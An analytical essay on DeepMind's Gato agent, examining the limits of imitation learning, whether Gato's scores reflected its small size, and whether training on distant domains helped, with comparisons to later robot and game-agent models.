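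These results don't contradict Gwern's general point, since a network trained by imitation can still beat a noisy or inconsistent expert. But they are weak evidence that Gato often did so, and no reason to expect a network trained only by imitation to find a strategy that none of its demonstrators had used.

Imitation can also fail when the expert has information that the imitator lacks. Suppose a BabyAI level hides a key in one of two rooms. The scripted bot has the key's location and goes straight there. An imitator without that information sees the same corridor followed by a left turn in half the recordings and a right turn in the other half, so it learns to guess. A larger network would match those odds more accurately, but it still wouldn't learn to look in one room and then try the other, because the bot never had to search.

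Other weaknesses of imitation should shrink with scale. A small mistake can put an agent in a situation that its expert never encountered, so it has no example of how to recover. If an imitator has a 0.1% chance of such a mistake at each step and never recovers, it loses about 5 steps on average in a 100-step episode and about 19 in a 200-step one. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because a longer episode has more chances for a mistake and more steps to lose after one. A better network makes fewer mistakes, so some of the gap between an imitator and its expert can close without any new kind of training.

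### Data that needs no trained agent

The other data sources that Reed and colleagues suggested would relax the need for experts to different degrees.

Recordings of people, such as the *Bleeding Edge* games, remove the need to train an agent first. A network trained on such data can learn anything people do often enough for someone to record it, which covers far more than 604 tasks. How well it can perform then depends on human skill and on the ways Gwern described for a network to exceed its teacher.

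To use online video, developers can train a separate model to infer the missing actions, using a smaller set of recordings that include them. This model predicts each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one because the later frames show the result. If the screen shifts to the left, for example, the player probably turned right. The model can then label a much larger collection of video to train an imitator. This works best when the video shows the same kind of body or controller as the labelled recordings. A video of a person folding laundry, for instance, does not directly provide the torques a two-fingered robot would need.

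Training an imitator on simulator data still requires a skilled agent to record, so the original objection still applies. More episodes from the same agent would cover more starting positions and more ways a task can unfold. This should make the imitator more reliable, but it would not add many new skills.

Reed and colleagues trained Gato to imitate recordings for simplicity, but wrote that they could in principle also train it with reinforcement learning, either on recordings or through its own actions.

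### Learning from practice

DeepMind took a step in this direction with a robot-arm agent that built on Gato. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a method that starts with demonstrations of a new task, usually 100 to 1,000. The developers fine-tune a copy of the general network on these demonstrations and let that copy attempt the task many times. They then add the recorded attempts and the original demonstrations to the main dataset and train a new general network on all of it.

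To measure the benefit of practice, the researchers compared this network with one trained only on the demonstrations. The network with practice data did better on all four tasks tested. Four is a small number of tasks, and the practice required extra robot time, so the result does not show that this was the most efficient way to improve. It does show that adding the robot's own attempts to the same demonstrations could produce a better agent.

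The developers then repeated the process on a larger scale, using many fine-tuned copies of an earlier, more limited RoboCat to generate data for the main version. The new general network performed about as well as those copies, or better, on most tasks. According to *RoboCat*, it also generalised better and adapted to a broader set of real-world tasks.

Sourbut could still have called this distillation, since one network was learning from several specialists. But the specialists were now fine-tuned versions of the general network, so the developers did not have to train a new expert from scratch for each task. This weakens nostalgebraist's complaint that Gato was an unnecessary extra step, because RoboCat's general network helped to produce the experts. RoboCat reduced the need for outside demonstrations, but people still had to choose and demonstrate each new task.

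How far an agent can improve through practice depends on what separates good attempts from bad ones. Consider a robot that uses two grips equally often. Grip A works 80% of the time and grip B works 20% of the time, so the robot succeeds in half its attempts. If its developers keep only the successes, 80% of the remaining recordings show grip A. A network that copies them will use grip A 80% of the time and succeed in

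$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

of its attempts. Another round raises this to about 76%, and further rounds bring it close to 80%. The training method is still imitation, but the choice of recordings adds information about what works, which the robot's own behaviour did not contain.

The improvement stops at 80% because the robot never tries a third grip. To improve further, it has to explore, either by varying its actions at random or by having some reason to try something new. A larger network would learn more accurately from the successful attempts, but it would not produce attempts that nobody had made.

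The method also depends on a reliable judge. Suppose the judge is a camera system that records every attempt with grip B as a success, even the failures. It would approve all the B attempts but only 80% of the A attempts. The next network would use grip B more often than before, so its true success rate would fall from 50% to about 47% while its recorded success rate rose.

SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses AI for more of this supervision. It is an agent for 3D virtual worlds, built on Google's Gemini model, and it first learns from recordings of people playing. When it moves to a new game, people do not have to demonstrate how to play. Instead, a Gemini model proposes tasks and scores the agent's attempts, and DeepMind uses the scored attempts to train the next version. The agent therefore depends on Gemini to choose useful tasks and recognise success, and Gemini learned much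 of what it knows from human writing and images. Human knowledge still guides the practice, though in a much more general form than a recording of the right button presses.

With a fixed set of recordings, extra computation mainly produces a closer copy of the experts, but an agent that practises can use that computation to generate new data, as long as the game gives it room to explore and the scores are accurate. Both conditions are easier to meet in a virtual world than with a physical robot, which moves in real time, wears out and may need someone to put the objects back after every attempt.

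A system can also rely less on experts by learning what actions do instead of which ones an expert would choose, as the RoboJEPA world models do. A recording of a robot knocking over a cup is a bad example to copy, but a model can still learn from it what happens when an arm hits a cup. The system can later choose an action that leaves the cup standing, even if no recording shows that exact movement. It still needs recorded actions for training, and a plan can fail if it depends on an event the model predicts badly.

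## Whether Gato's modest scores came from its small size

DeepMind trained Gato to imitate experts, but it fell well short of them on many tasks. Reed and colleagues suggested that a larger network would come closer, and supporters of scaling made a similar argument to critics who were unimpressed by Gato. If they were right, the low scores are weak evidence against the approach, since more computation could raise them. But too little training on each task, interference between tasks or poor inputs could have produced the same scores in a network of any size.

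### Scores by domain

*A Generalist Agent* includes a table of expert-normalised scores for twelve sources of simulated control tasks. The last column shows how many times training went through the recordings from each source, calculated by dividing the tokens Gato processed from the source by the tokens the source contained.

| Source | Tasks | Score | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2% | 2 |
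| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4% | 0.25 |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0% | 14 |
| Object manipulation | 4 | 83.8% | 1.3 |
| Sokoban | 1 | 68.0% | 23 |
| Control Suite, from joint readings | 30 | 63.6% | 1.1 |
| Modular RL | 38 | 62.9% | 0.6 |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8% | 6 |
| RGB Stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0% | 0.3 |
| Atari, extended set | 28 | 57.8% | 93 |
| Atari, main set | 51 | 30.9% | 40 |
| Control Suite, from camera images | 28 | 26.3% | 1 |

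Gato did much better in the Control Suite with joint readings than with camera images. But it scored 91.4% in DeepMind Lab, which also gives the agent only images, so images alone can't explain its low scores. The two Control Suite versions also had different experts, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With joint readings, Gato scored above 80% on 18 of the 30 Control Suite tasks but 50% or lower on nine.

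More training on a task's recordings did not reliably bring a higher score. Gato saw only about a quarter of the DeepMind Lab recordings and came close to its expert, but it went through the main Atari set about 40 times and reached 30.9%. The experts may be part of the reason, since the DeepMind Lab expert may have been weak at some levels, while most of the Atari experts were better than the average human player. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of the 51 main Atari games, and scored more than twice as high in 11.

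### More than 450 of 604 tasks

The paper's headline result is that Gato scored above half of expert level on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, or about three quarters. But eight of the 604 are text and image datasets, which have no expert score. The paper's table of scores by domain also leaves out 54 control tasks: the 52 with randomly varied bodies, the 3D playroom and the real robot. If the 450 all come from the 542 tasks in the table, Gato scored above half of expert level on at least 83% of them.

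DeepMind Lab makes the result look better because it supplies 254 of the tasks. Eighteen of its levels generate a new map for every episode. The rest are hand-built, and each reuses almost the same map, with changes mainly in details such as wall colours and lighting. The designers built these levels to test a range of skills, such as climbing stairs or using a tool, so they are not copies of each other. Still, counting each one as a task makes one environment nearly half of the total. If Gato passed the halfway mark on all 254, it did so on about 196 of the other 288, or 68%.

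The average score also depends on the weighting. It is about 65% if the twelve sources count equally and about 76% if all tasks count equally. Leaving out DeepMind Lab lowers the per-task average to 62%. The comparison of three model sizes weighted domains equally, so the largest model's final score there was probably closer to 65% than to 76%.

### An Atari specialist of the same size

DeepMind also trained a network with Gato's architecture and the same 1.18 billion parameters on only the 51 main Atari games. This specialist beat the average human in 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. In the other seven, the experts it imitated also scored below the human average, so 44 was about the most that could be expected. Reed and colleagues took the result as a sign that a larger Gato might do better.

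However, the Atari specialist was no larger than Gato, so 1.18 billion parameters are evidently enough to play these games well. Size could still explain Gato's lower scores if its other 553 tasks took up capacity needed for Atari. The specialist had about 23 million parameters per game, while Gato had about 2 million per task.

The specialist may also have had much more training on Atari. The main Atari set supplied 9.5% of Gato's training samples, or about 50 billion tokens. Reed and colleagues do not say how long they trained the specialist, but if they trained it for the same million steps as Gato, it would have processed more than ten times as many Atari tokens and gone through the recordings about 400 times, compared with Gato's 40. A network usually learns less from each repetition of the same examples, so the additional training alone probably does not explain the 21 extra games.

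Gato's scores on the two Atari sets give some support to the idea that its modest scores came from limited practice. Gato trained nearly twice as much on each game in the extended set as on each game in the main set, and its average score was also nearly twice as high. But the two sets contain different games and had different experts, so the extra training may not be the reason.

Interference between tasks may also have lowered Gato's scores. All of its tasks share the same parameters, so an adjustment that improves its walking may make its Atari play worse. A larger network might reduce this interference, but so might a better training mixture. The Atari specialist was no larger than Gato, but it avoided interference from robots, mazes and text because it trained only on Atari.

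More experiments could have distinguished between these explanations. DeepMind could have tested the specialist after 50 billion Atari tokens, the amount Gato received. If it still did much better than Gato, its extra training would not be the reason. A steep rise in Atari scores from the 79-million-parameter Gato to the 1.18-billion-parameter one would also have suggested that a larger model would do better, but Reed and colleagues published only the average over all domains for each size.

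They also thought that reinforcement learning on the same recordings might bring Gato closer to its Atari experts without a larger network.

A larger Gato might also have needed more Atari recordings to avoid memorising them. The main Atari set averaged about 1,240 recordings per game, compared with 100,000 for each BabyAI level.

### A much smaller Meta-World specialist

The Meta-World result makes it harder to attribute Gato's modest scores to its small size. DeepMind trained a specialist model with only 79 million parameters on all 50 Meta-World tasks, and it succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. Its success rate was 96.4% on basketball, which the open model JAT failed completely. The specialist had about 1.6 million parameters per task, slightly fewer than Gato, so having few parameters per task does not by itself prevent good performance, at least when the tasks are as closely related as these.

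Gato's 87.0% on Meta-World is not directly comparable with the specialist's score, which was about ten points higher. The specialist's score is the share of attempts in which it reached the goal, while Gato's is its total reward relative to the expert's. A robot arm that opens a drawer slowly can succeed and still earn less reward than the expert. Gato also received the exact state of the simulated physics, while the specialist had only the standard observations, and Gato covered 45 tasks to the specialist's 50.

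In other domains, Gato lost little by being a generalist. On the real robot, it stacked unfamiliar shapes about as well as a specialist trained by imitation. Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts with one group of objects and 66.5% with another, while the specialist succeeded in 23% and 66%. On BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI task, Gato scored 75%. Two earlier systems trained on that level alone had scored 77% and 90%, but they used a million demonstrations, ten times as many as DeepMind collected for each level.

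If Gato lacked capacity, this affected some domains much more than others. The 51 Atari games have different pictures, rules and controls, so they may need more separate knowledge than 50 tasks for the same robot arm. That would fit both specialist results, but so would differences in training and interference.

### Why DeepMind kept Gato small

Training a larger Gato would have been the obvious test, but DeepMind stopped at about 1.2 billion parameters because it wanted the same network to control a real robot arm in real time. A simulator can pause while the network calculates, but physical objects keep moving. The arm was designed to take a new command 20 times a second, which left 50 milliseconds for each decision.

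Even at that size, Reed and colleagues had to make two changes to run Gato on the robot's RTX 3090 graphics cards:

- They cut the context from 1,024 tokens to a single timestep. The two camera images alone took up 128 tokens in each timestep.
- They had the network produce all the values of an action in one pass, where it normally generates them one at a time. To prepare it for this, they replaced the action tokens in its training input with zeros.

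Gato still missed the deadline for each decision by about 10 milliseconds, so it made roughly 17 decisions a second. Its context held only one timestep, so it had no record of previous timesteps and no room for a demonstration in its prompt. The stacking results therefore came from a more restricted system than the game results did.

DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could run fast enough to control a real robot, but the robot accounted for only one of the 596 control tasks. The other 595 were all simulated, so a larger version could have run as slowly as necessary on them. Because DeepMind chose to build one network for all the tasks, the paper doesn't show how much a larger network would have improved the simulated scores.

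### Larger robot models

By 2026 many robot systems had more parameters than Gato. Most were vision-language-action models, which developers build by taking a network already trained on images and text, often called the backbone, and adding a component that turns its internal representations into movements. These systems differ from Gato in more than size, so the most useful evidence about the effect of size comes from teams that trained models of several sizes on the same data.

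*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the robotics company Generalist in November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. The models with 1 billion parameters, almost exactly Gato's size, soon stopped benefiting from more training, while models with 6 billion and 7 billion parameters continued to improve.

This suggests that a network of Gato's size can be too small for a large and varied collection of robot data. But Generalist compared models of different sizes by how accurately they predicted the next action in a task held out of training, and better predictions do not guarantee that a robot will succeed more often. Its real-robot tests varied the amount of pretraining data, not the model size. The company also notes that earlier research found ossification in language models with only about 10 million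 parameters, so the size at which learning stalls must depend on the data. That size could be different for Gato's simulated tasks.

The comparison in *StarVLA-α* (2026) is closer to Gato's situation, because a single network was trained on several robot benchmarks together. Increasing the backbone from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters raised the success rate from 52.1% to 70.2% on one set of tasks and from 50.7% to 57.3% on another. Going from 4 billion to 8 billion added only about one point to each. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks that the smallest model had nearly mastered, size made almost no difference. A generalist model can therefore be too small for its mixture of tasks, but further increases in size may soon bring little improvement.

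Tests on real robots also favour larger models. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, trained models of three sizes on the same 20,000 hours of movements that people had recorded with handheld grippers. The models then tidied, packed and organised objects in places they had not seen in training. Average success was 61% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 75% for the 5-billion one and 79% for the 10-billion one. The improvement was largest on storing shoes, from 58% to 92%, but on tidying a sofa the largest model did slightly worse than the middle one.

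Xiaomi also varied the amount of data, keeping the model at 5 billion parameters. Without any of the recordings, the robot succeeded in 26% of attempts. With an eighth of the recordings it succeeded in 53%, and with the full set, 75%. During pretraining, the amount of data affected the prediction error more than the model size did, and the team concluded that data was the main bottleneck. Models trained on an eighth or a quarter of the recordings eventually overfit. A larger Gato could also have overfit its small Atari collection.

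Whether extra parameters help can depend on the training method. *LAP* (2026) compares two ways of training robot models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. With LAP's own method, which uses actions expressed in language, the error on held-out data fell at each larger size. With a replica of the method behind π0.5, a leading robot model, the error stopped falling and then rose. Someone who had tried only the π0.5 method might have concluded that robot control does not benefit from models this large.

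A small network can also play games well if it has enough suitable data. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate more than 8,300 hours of human play. Their best model is competitive with human players in a variety of 3D games and runs in real time on a consumer graphics card, the same class of hardware that limited Gato. Gato played different games, but the result is a reason to doubt that fast, skilful play requires a much larger network.

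### A 552-billion-parameter backbone

The largest recent comparison, *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), includes models far larger than any DeepMind could have used in 2022. It attached the same type of action component to backbones with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters and trained only that component. The table gives success rates on LIBERO, on a version of LIBERO with altered objects and scenes, and on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

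| Backbone | LIBERO | Altered LIBERO | RoboCasa, 30 demonstrations per task | RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% | 22.4% | 45.2% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% | 23.2% | 42.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 43.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% | not given | not given |
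| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% | 30.7% | 54.9% |

The 552-billion-parameter backbone did best in every column. Going from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters had little effect on RoboCasa and no consistent effect on the altered LIBERO tasks. Results from those smaller backbones alone would have given no reason to predict the jump at 552 billion.

It is also unclear whether size caused the jump. The largest backbone comes from a different developer, which trained it differently. It also received 568 tokens for each RoboCasa observation, while the others received 212. A fair test would compare it with a smaller model from the same family, given the same input.

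The parameters that Yu and colleagues added also contained knowledge from images and text, and robot training did not change them. Reed and colleagues had instead suggested giving Gato more capacity to learn its control tasks. ScaleVLA is better evidence that a network with more general knowledge needs fewer demonstrations. With five demonstrations per task on one part of LIBERO, success rose from 39.4% with a 2-billion-parameter backbone to 77.4% with the largest. With 50 demonstrations, it rose only from 85.6% to 95.4%, and a 32-billion-parameter backbone did just as well as the largest.

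On a real robot, the 552-billion-parameter system plugged in a phone charger in nine out of ten attempts, while a 2-billion-parameter version succeeded in four. If the two were equally reliable, the larger one would lead by at least that much by chance about 3% of the time. But π0.5's backbone, also much smaller but already trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded eight times, so on this task that training was nearly as useful as a far larger network.

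General knowledge can also let a model complete some robot tasks without any robot training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose movements directly in RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. It averaged 22.5% success, ahead of all 40 publicly ranked robot models, the best of which reached 19.3%. Its strength was understanding what the task required. On tasks that needed precision, it succeeded only 4% of the time, while one specialised robot model reached 20.4%. Astra also received written task descriptions, which the robot models did not have. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged less than 1% with the same controls, so being a large language model is not enough to do well on these tasks.

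Company demonstrations of newer robot models seldom isolate the effect of size. In April 2026 Generalist reported that its GEN-1 model averaged 99% success on three tasks where GEN-0 had averaged 64%. GEN-1 had more data and computation, but Generalist also changed how the model was trained and run, and added learning from experience.

These studies make it likely that Gato's small size lowered its scores on at least some tasks, since models with 1 billion or 2 billion parameters repeatedly did worse than somewhat larger ones on broad collections of robot data. They don't show that size was the main cause of its low Atari and image-based scores. The most direct evidence on that question is still the Atari specialist, which reached human level in nearly twice as many games as Gato with no extra parameters.

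### How large models keep up with a robot

DeepMind's method gave the network only one control step, 50 milliseconds, to choose an action. The 552-billion-parameter ScaleVLA system has a median response time of 216 milliseconds in RoboCasa, more than four times too slow for that limit. It can still control a robot because each response contains a chunk of future actions. In the LIBERO tests, it predicts 16 actions and carries out eight before taking a new observation. At 20 actions a second, those eight would last 400 milliseconds, nearly twice the response time. In one set of two-handed tasks, it prepares the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

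The disadvantage is that later actions in a chunk depend on an old observation. If an object slips after the first action, the robot may make several more movements before it can react.

The system also leaves most of its parameters unused for any one token, because its backbone is a mixture of experts, a network that processes each token with only a few of its many parts. (These "experts" are unrelated to the agents that Gato copied.) Yu and colleagues run only the first half of the backbone's layers, generate no text, and reuse the result for the whole chunk. The network has 276 times as many parameters as the smallest one they tested but takes only 1.9 times as long to respond. However, it needs four high-end H200 processors, while the smaller models need one.

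A robot can finish a task sooner even when its system takes longer to respond. In the charger test, the largest system took the longest to calculate each chunk, at 384 milliseconds, but its successful attempts lasted a median of 114 seconds, compared with 147 for the 2-billion-parameter version. It aligned and inserted the plug more quickly.

Another solution is to divide the work between two networks. Zhang and colleagues describe Helix, a system from Figure AI in which a large, slow vision-language model interprets the scene and passes its output to a smaller, faster network that updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. The large model can take longer to run because the small one handles the moment-to-moment corrections.

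Developers have also relaxed the limit on memory. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that keeps 30 seconds of video in its context. At the speed of DeepMind's robot arm, that would be 600 timesteps, while Gato had to work with one. The longer context has room for a demonstration, and the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on ten short tasks after seeing one example of each.

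Using the largest general-purpose models for every movement is still slow and expensive. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) used 1.13 billion tokens for 50 attempts at RoboDojo tasks under Astra's direct control, or about 23 million per attempt. Letting π0.5 carry out part of the work cut this to about 12 million, and the combination succeeded in 48% of attempts. The team found that Astra's response time still limited its practical use.

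## Whether training in one domain helped in another

The case for scaling up a generalist depends on the assumption that training on some tasks helps a network learn others. Most of Gato's published scores cannot test this because they come from tasks in its training data. DeepMind therefore also compared how well networks with different pretraining learned tasks that had been held out of the training data.

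### Four held-out tasks

*A Generalist Agent* reports results for four held-out tasks, each from a different domain. In the Control Suite task, a cart moves back and forth to swing a pole upright. The Meta-World task is assembly with a simulated robot arm. In DeepMind Lab, the agent has to collect the green apples first and then the gold one. The last task is the Atari game Boxing.

Reed and colleagues compared networks with four kinds of pretraining:

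- all of Gato's data except the held-out tasks
- only data from the same domain as the held-out task
- only text and images, with no control data
- none, so that fine-tuning started from random parameters

They fine-tuned each network on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations of the held-out task, and repeated the process with three random selections of demonstrations.

| Held-out task | Input | Best pretraining | Text and images alone, compared with no pretraining |
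|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Numbers | All data, then same domain | No benefit |
| Assembly | Numbers | All data, then same domain, by a smaller margin | Worse |
| Collecting apples | Images | Same domain, with no visible gain from adding the rest | Better |
| Boxing | Images | None | Apparently worse |

The cart and assembly results are the paper's best evidence that breadth helped. Reed and colleagues do not say whether they pretrained every version for the same length. If they did, the network with all the data spent only about 18% of its training on the Control Suite and 9% on Meta-World, yet it learned the new tasks better than networks trained only on the Control Suite or only on Meta-World.

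It is less clear which of the other data helped. Gato's full mixture included Atari games and web pages, but also several sources of simulated walkers and robot arms, which have much more in common with a cart and pole. Text and images alone gave no benefit on either task, so the simulated bodies are the most likely source of the benefit. Reed and colleagues could have tested this by pretraining a network on all the simulated bodies and nothing else, but they did not.

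The apple task could hardly have shown a benefit from training in other domains, because the network pretrained only on DeepMind Lab almost reached the maximum reward of 19. That network had trained on 254 other levels, most of them hand-built on nearly the same map.

Training on text and images, without control data, did help with the apple task. Reed and colleagues suggest that DeepMind Lab's scenes look natural enough for a network that has learned to caption photographs to recognise some of what is in them. The same training didn't help with the cart-and-pole task, which counts against another explanation, that training on any data moves a network's parameters from their random starting values into a range where learning is easier.

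On the Atari game Boxing, even the network pretrained on dozens of other Atari games seemed to do worse than one trained from scratch. Reed and colleagues attribute this to the game's appearance, which is very different from the rest of the data, and cite earlier research that found little transfer between randomly chosen Atari games. Training on one task can therefore be of little help with another, even in the same domain.

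Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, particularly with only one from Atari, and the networks all had 364 million parameters.

DeepMind's scoring method made the results look better than they were. DeepMind tested each network every 100 steps during fine-tuning, with 10 attempts per test, and reported the highest average over any five consecutive tests. Fine-tuning lasted 10,000 steps, enough for 20 separate averages of 50 attempts each. If an agent succeeded in half its attempts throughout, without ever improving, the highest of 20 such averages would typically be about 63%. All four kinds of pretraining had the same advantage, so it need not have changed their order. But someone with a single demonstration of a new task would not normally have 1,000 practice attempts with which to choose the best version of the network.

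Reed and colleagues also looked for shared structure inside Gato. They took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks, averaged the network's internal vectors from halfway through its layers, and plotted the results in two dimensions. Tasks from the same domain were close together, and the held-out cart task was next to another task from the Control Suite. Text overlapped with web pages that contained images, while the control tasks formed separate clusters. This fits the fine-tuning results, although two tasks can be far apart on such a plot and still use some of the same skills.

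### Stacking blue on green

The largest benefit from pretraining came on the real robot. Every stacking episode in Gato's pretraining data showed the red object being placed on the blue one. A new test required stacking blue on green, with object shapes that were also missing from pretraining. People used a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations of this task in 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these demonstrations, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained on them from scratch succeeded in one of 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

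The network that had not been pretrained still learned what the task was. It consistently moved the arm towards the blue object, and occasionally picked it up and placed it on the green one, but the stack almost never stayed up. It lacked the precision that Gato had been able to develop in pretraining, from about 400,000 episodes of block stacking, 800 times the number of new demonstrations. Gripping an awkward shape, lifting it and letting go at the right moment are much the same whatever the colours are.

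The comparison therefore shows that pretraining helped, but not that training on Atari, mazes or web pages did. To test whether it did, DeepMind would have had to compare Gato with a network pretrained only on stacking.

An appendix to the paper contains a comparison of this kind, for the simulated task of stacking a red object on a blue one when the shapes are unfamiliar. The network pretrained only on stacking did best overall. It matched a strong baseline after one demonstration and beat it with more. The baseline was trained with CRR, the method used to train Gato's object-manipulation experts. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that a network of Gato's size could learn a new task from less data if it gave up some of its breadth.

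A network pretrained only on the Control Suite also beat the one pretrained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on many demonstrations. This is hard to explain, because only the full mixture includes block stacking. Reed and colleagues suggest that Gato may not have used what it learned from text when it adapted to the robot. That could explain why the text didn't help, but not why a network pretrained without stacking data did better.

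### A demonstration in the prompt

In early tests in environments that Gato had not trained on, a demonstration in the prompt did not significantly improve performance over no prompt, so demonstrations could not replace fine-tuning.

Gato's short context window is a plausible reason for the failure. In the stacking task, the camera images alone would fill the window within 0.4 seconds of a 20-second episode, and the window also had to hold the agent's own attempt. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what a network of Gato's size could learn from a complete demonstration.

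### Close relatives or larger models

nostalgebraist took these results as support for a narrower training mixture than Gato's. Kokotajlo still expected distant tasks to help once models were larger and had more tasks to learn from.

The disagreement is about how the value of distant data changes with the size of the network. For a network with N parameters, that value can be written as

$$T(N) = P_{\text{all}}(N) - P_{\text{close}}(N)$$

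where P_all is the performance on a new task after pretraining on everything, and P_close is the performance after pretraining only on closely related data. T is positive if the distant data helped. Kokotajlo's prediction was that T would become large and positive as N grew, which nostalgebraist granted might happen.

Reed and colleagues compared pretraining on all the data with pretraining on only closely related data at just one network size, 364 million parameters. Their other stacking experiment showed that success after pretraining on everything rose with size, but not whether the distant data became more helpful. Suppose a larger network raises that success rate from 40% to 60%. If the rate with only closely related data rises from 50% to 70%, the distant data still lowers success by 10 points. If it rises only to 55%, the distant data now raises success by 5 points. For block stacking,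 DeepMind already had networks of all three sizes pretrained on everything, but only one pretrained on stacking alone. Pretraining two more on stacking alone, at 79 million and 1.18 billion parameters, would have shown how the effect of the distant data changed with size.

T could also rise to zero and stay there. A larger network has more room to store unrelated tasks without interference, so training on distant data might stop hurting performance without ever improving it. Such a generalist would be convenient, but it would learn new tasks no faster than a specialist.

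### Pooling robots and games

The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) came closer to varying network size and data together. It pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot and compared networks trained on the pool with networks trained on one robot's data. Laboratories with little data generally got better results from networks trained on the pool. For robots that already had large datasets, a network with about 35 million parameters did worse when trained on the pooled data than on the robot's own. A network with 55 billion parameters did not do worse with the pooled data, and it learned some skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings.

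Kokotajlo's view predicts this pattern. But the larger network had also learned from images and text on the web, so size was not the only difference. Apart from the web material, all the data came from robots handling objects, a much narrower mixture than Gato's.

DeepMind found similar benefits among video games with SIMA (2024). It trained agents on recordings of people following written instructions in commercial 3D games. On average, an agent trained on many games did better in each than an agent trained on that game alone. An agent trained only on other games did nearly as well in a new game as the agent trained on that game. The games have different rules, but they all show the player a 3D scene and use a keyboard and mouse, whereas Atari Boxing and a simulated robot arm have no such features in common.

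Agents with different controls can learn from each other's recordings if the training separates what should happen from how to bring it about. Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) tested this in BabyAI's grid worlds in *Making Universal Policies Universal*. They gave agents different sets of moves, so that one could only turn and walk forward, for instance, while another could step diagonally. They trained a single planner on the pooled recordings of six agents to predict the next three observations on the way to a goal. A separate small model for each agent then predicted which of that agent's moves would produce each change.

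The pooled planner improved task completion by up to 42.2% compared with training on one agent's recordings. It also produced more transfer than ordinary imitation learning with a separate output for each agent. The planner needed information about each agent's abilities, since it could otherwise plan a diagonal step for an agent that had to turn first. Gato predicted actions directly and had no such shared planner. Hoepner and colleagues tested transfer between bodies in the same grid worlds, so their result does not show that the method would work between domains as different as Gato's.

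### One network for robots, games and phones

Szot, Mazoure and colleagues at Apple and Georgia Tech later repeated part of Gato's experiment across more varied domains. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), they trained a single network, the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), to control robot arms and household robots, play video games and operate phone apps. GEA started from a model already trained on images and text.

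To test the effect of mixing domains, they trained a version with about 500 million parameters on either one domain or all of them, using roughly a third of the control data. Separately, they repeated the all-domain training with three random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements such as the order of the training examples. The table combines the two experiments. The Procgen figures are percentages of expert performance, and the others are success rates.

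| Benchmark | One domain | All domains, main comparison | All domains, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, a robot arm at a table | 35.5% | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| Habitat Pick, a household robot | 54.5% | 57.0% | 49.5% |
| BabyAI, grid worlds | 82.1% | 84.7% | 81.7% |
| AndroidControl, phone apps | 48.9% | 50.5% | 49.2% |
| Procgen, video games | 23.7% | 24.5% | 27.2% |

Szot and colleagues concluded from the main comparison that training on everything helped on every benchmark, but the averages over three seeds make this doubtful. On Habitat Pick and BabyAI, the averages are lower than the results of training on that domain alone, and on AndroidControl they are almost the same. Only CALVIN improved by much more than the variation between runs, though Procgen showed a less clear improvement. The mixture also included a benchmark closely related to CALVIN, Meta-World, which involves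 a robot arm too. Each single-domain result comes from one run, so the true differences could be larger or smaller.

Szot and colleagues also trained the network on every pair of five domains. Adding some of the other domains greatly improved results on CALVIN and Procgen, and adding Procgen slightly improved results on AndroidControl. Results on Habitat Pick and BabyAI got worse with several of the other domains. As with Gato, the effect of data from distant domains depended on the task.

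Pretraining on images and text made a much larger difference than adding control domains. When the researchers started the same architecture from random parameters, its success rate fell from 48% to zero on CALVIN and from 57% to 9% on Habitat Pick. With only the vision component pretrained, the rates were 13% and 34.5%. In Gato's experiment, training on text and images had not helped with the cart and pole and had hurt performance on the assembly task. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. GEA had to recognise objects through a camera and follow written instructions, while the two Gato tasks required neither.

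Training on one set of games did not improve performance on another. In a second phase, the full 7-billion-parameter GEA was trained with reinforcement learning on Procgen, Habitat Pick and a planning task. Its Procgen score rose from 36.1% to 44.0%, but its Atari score fell from 40.3% to 32.7%. Szot and colleagues consider Procgen and Atari games structurally similar and attribute the drop to leaving Atari out of the second phase.

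In the GEA experiments, larger starting models also made better agents. But the researchers compared training on one domain with training on all domains only at 500 million parameters. Mixing domains sometimes helped, but the GEA results, like Gato's, don't show whether it helped larger networks more.

### New environments without fine-tuning

Some apparent transfer may come from the new demonstrations themselves. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) tested Retrieve and Play, a method with no pretraining on control tasks. It searches a few demonstrations of the new task for the observation closest to the current one, then repeats the action the expert took there.

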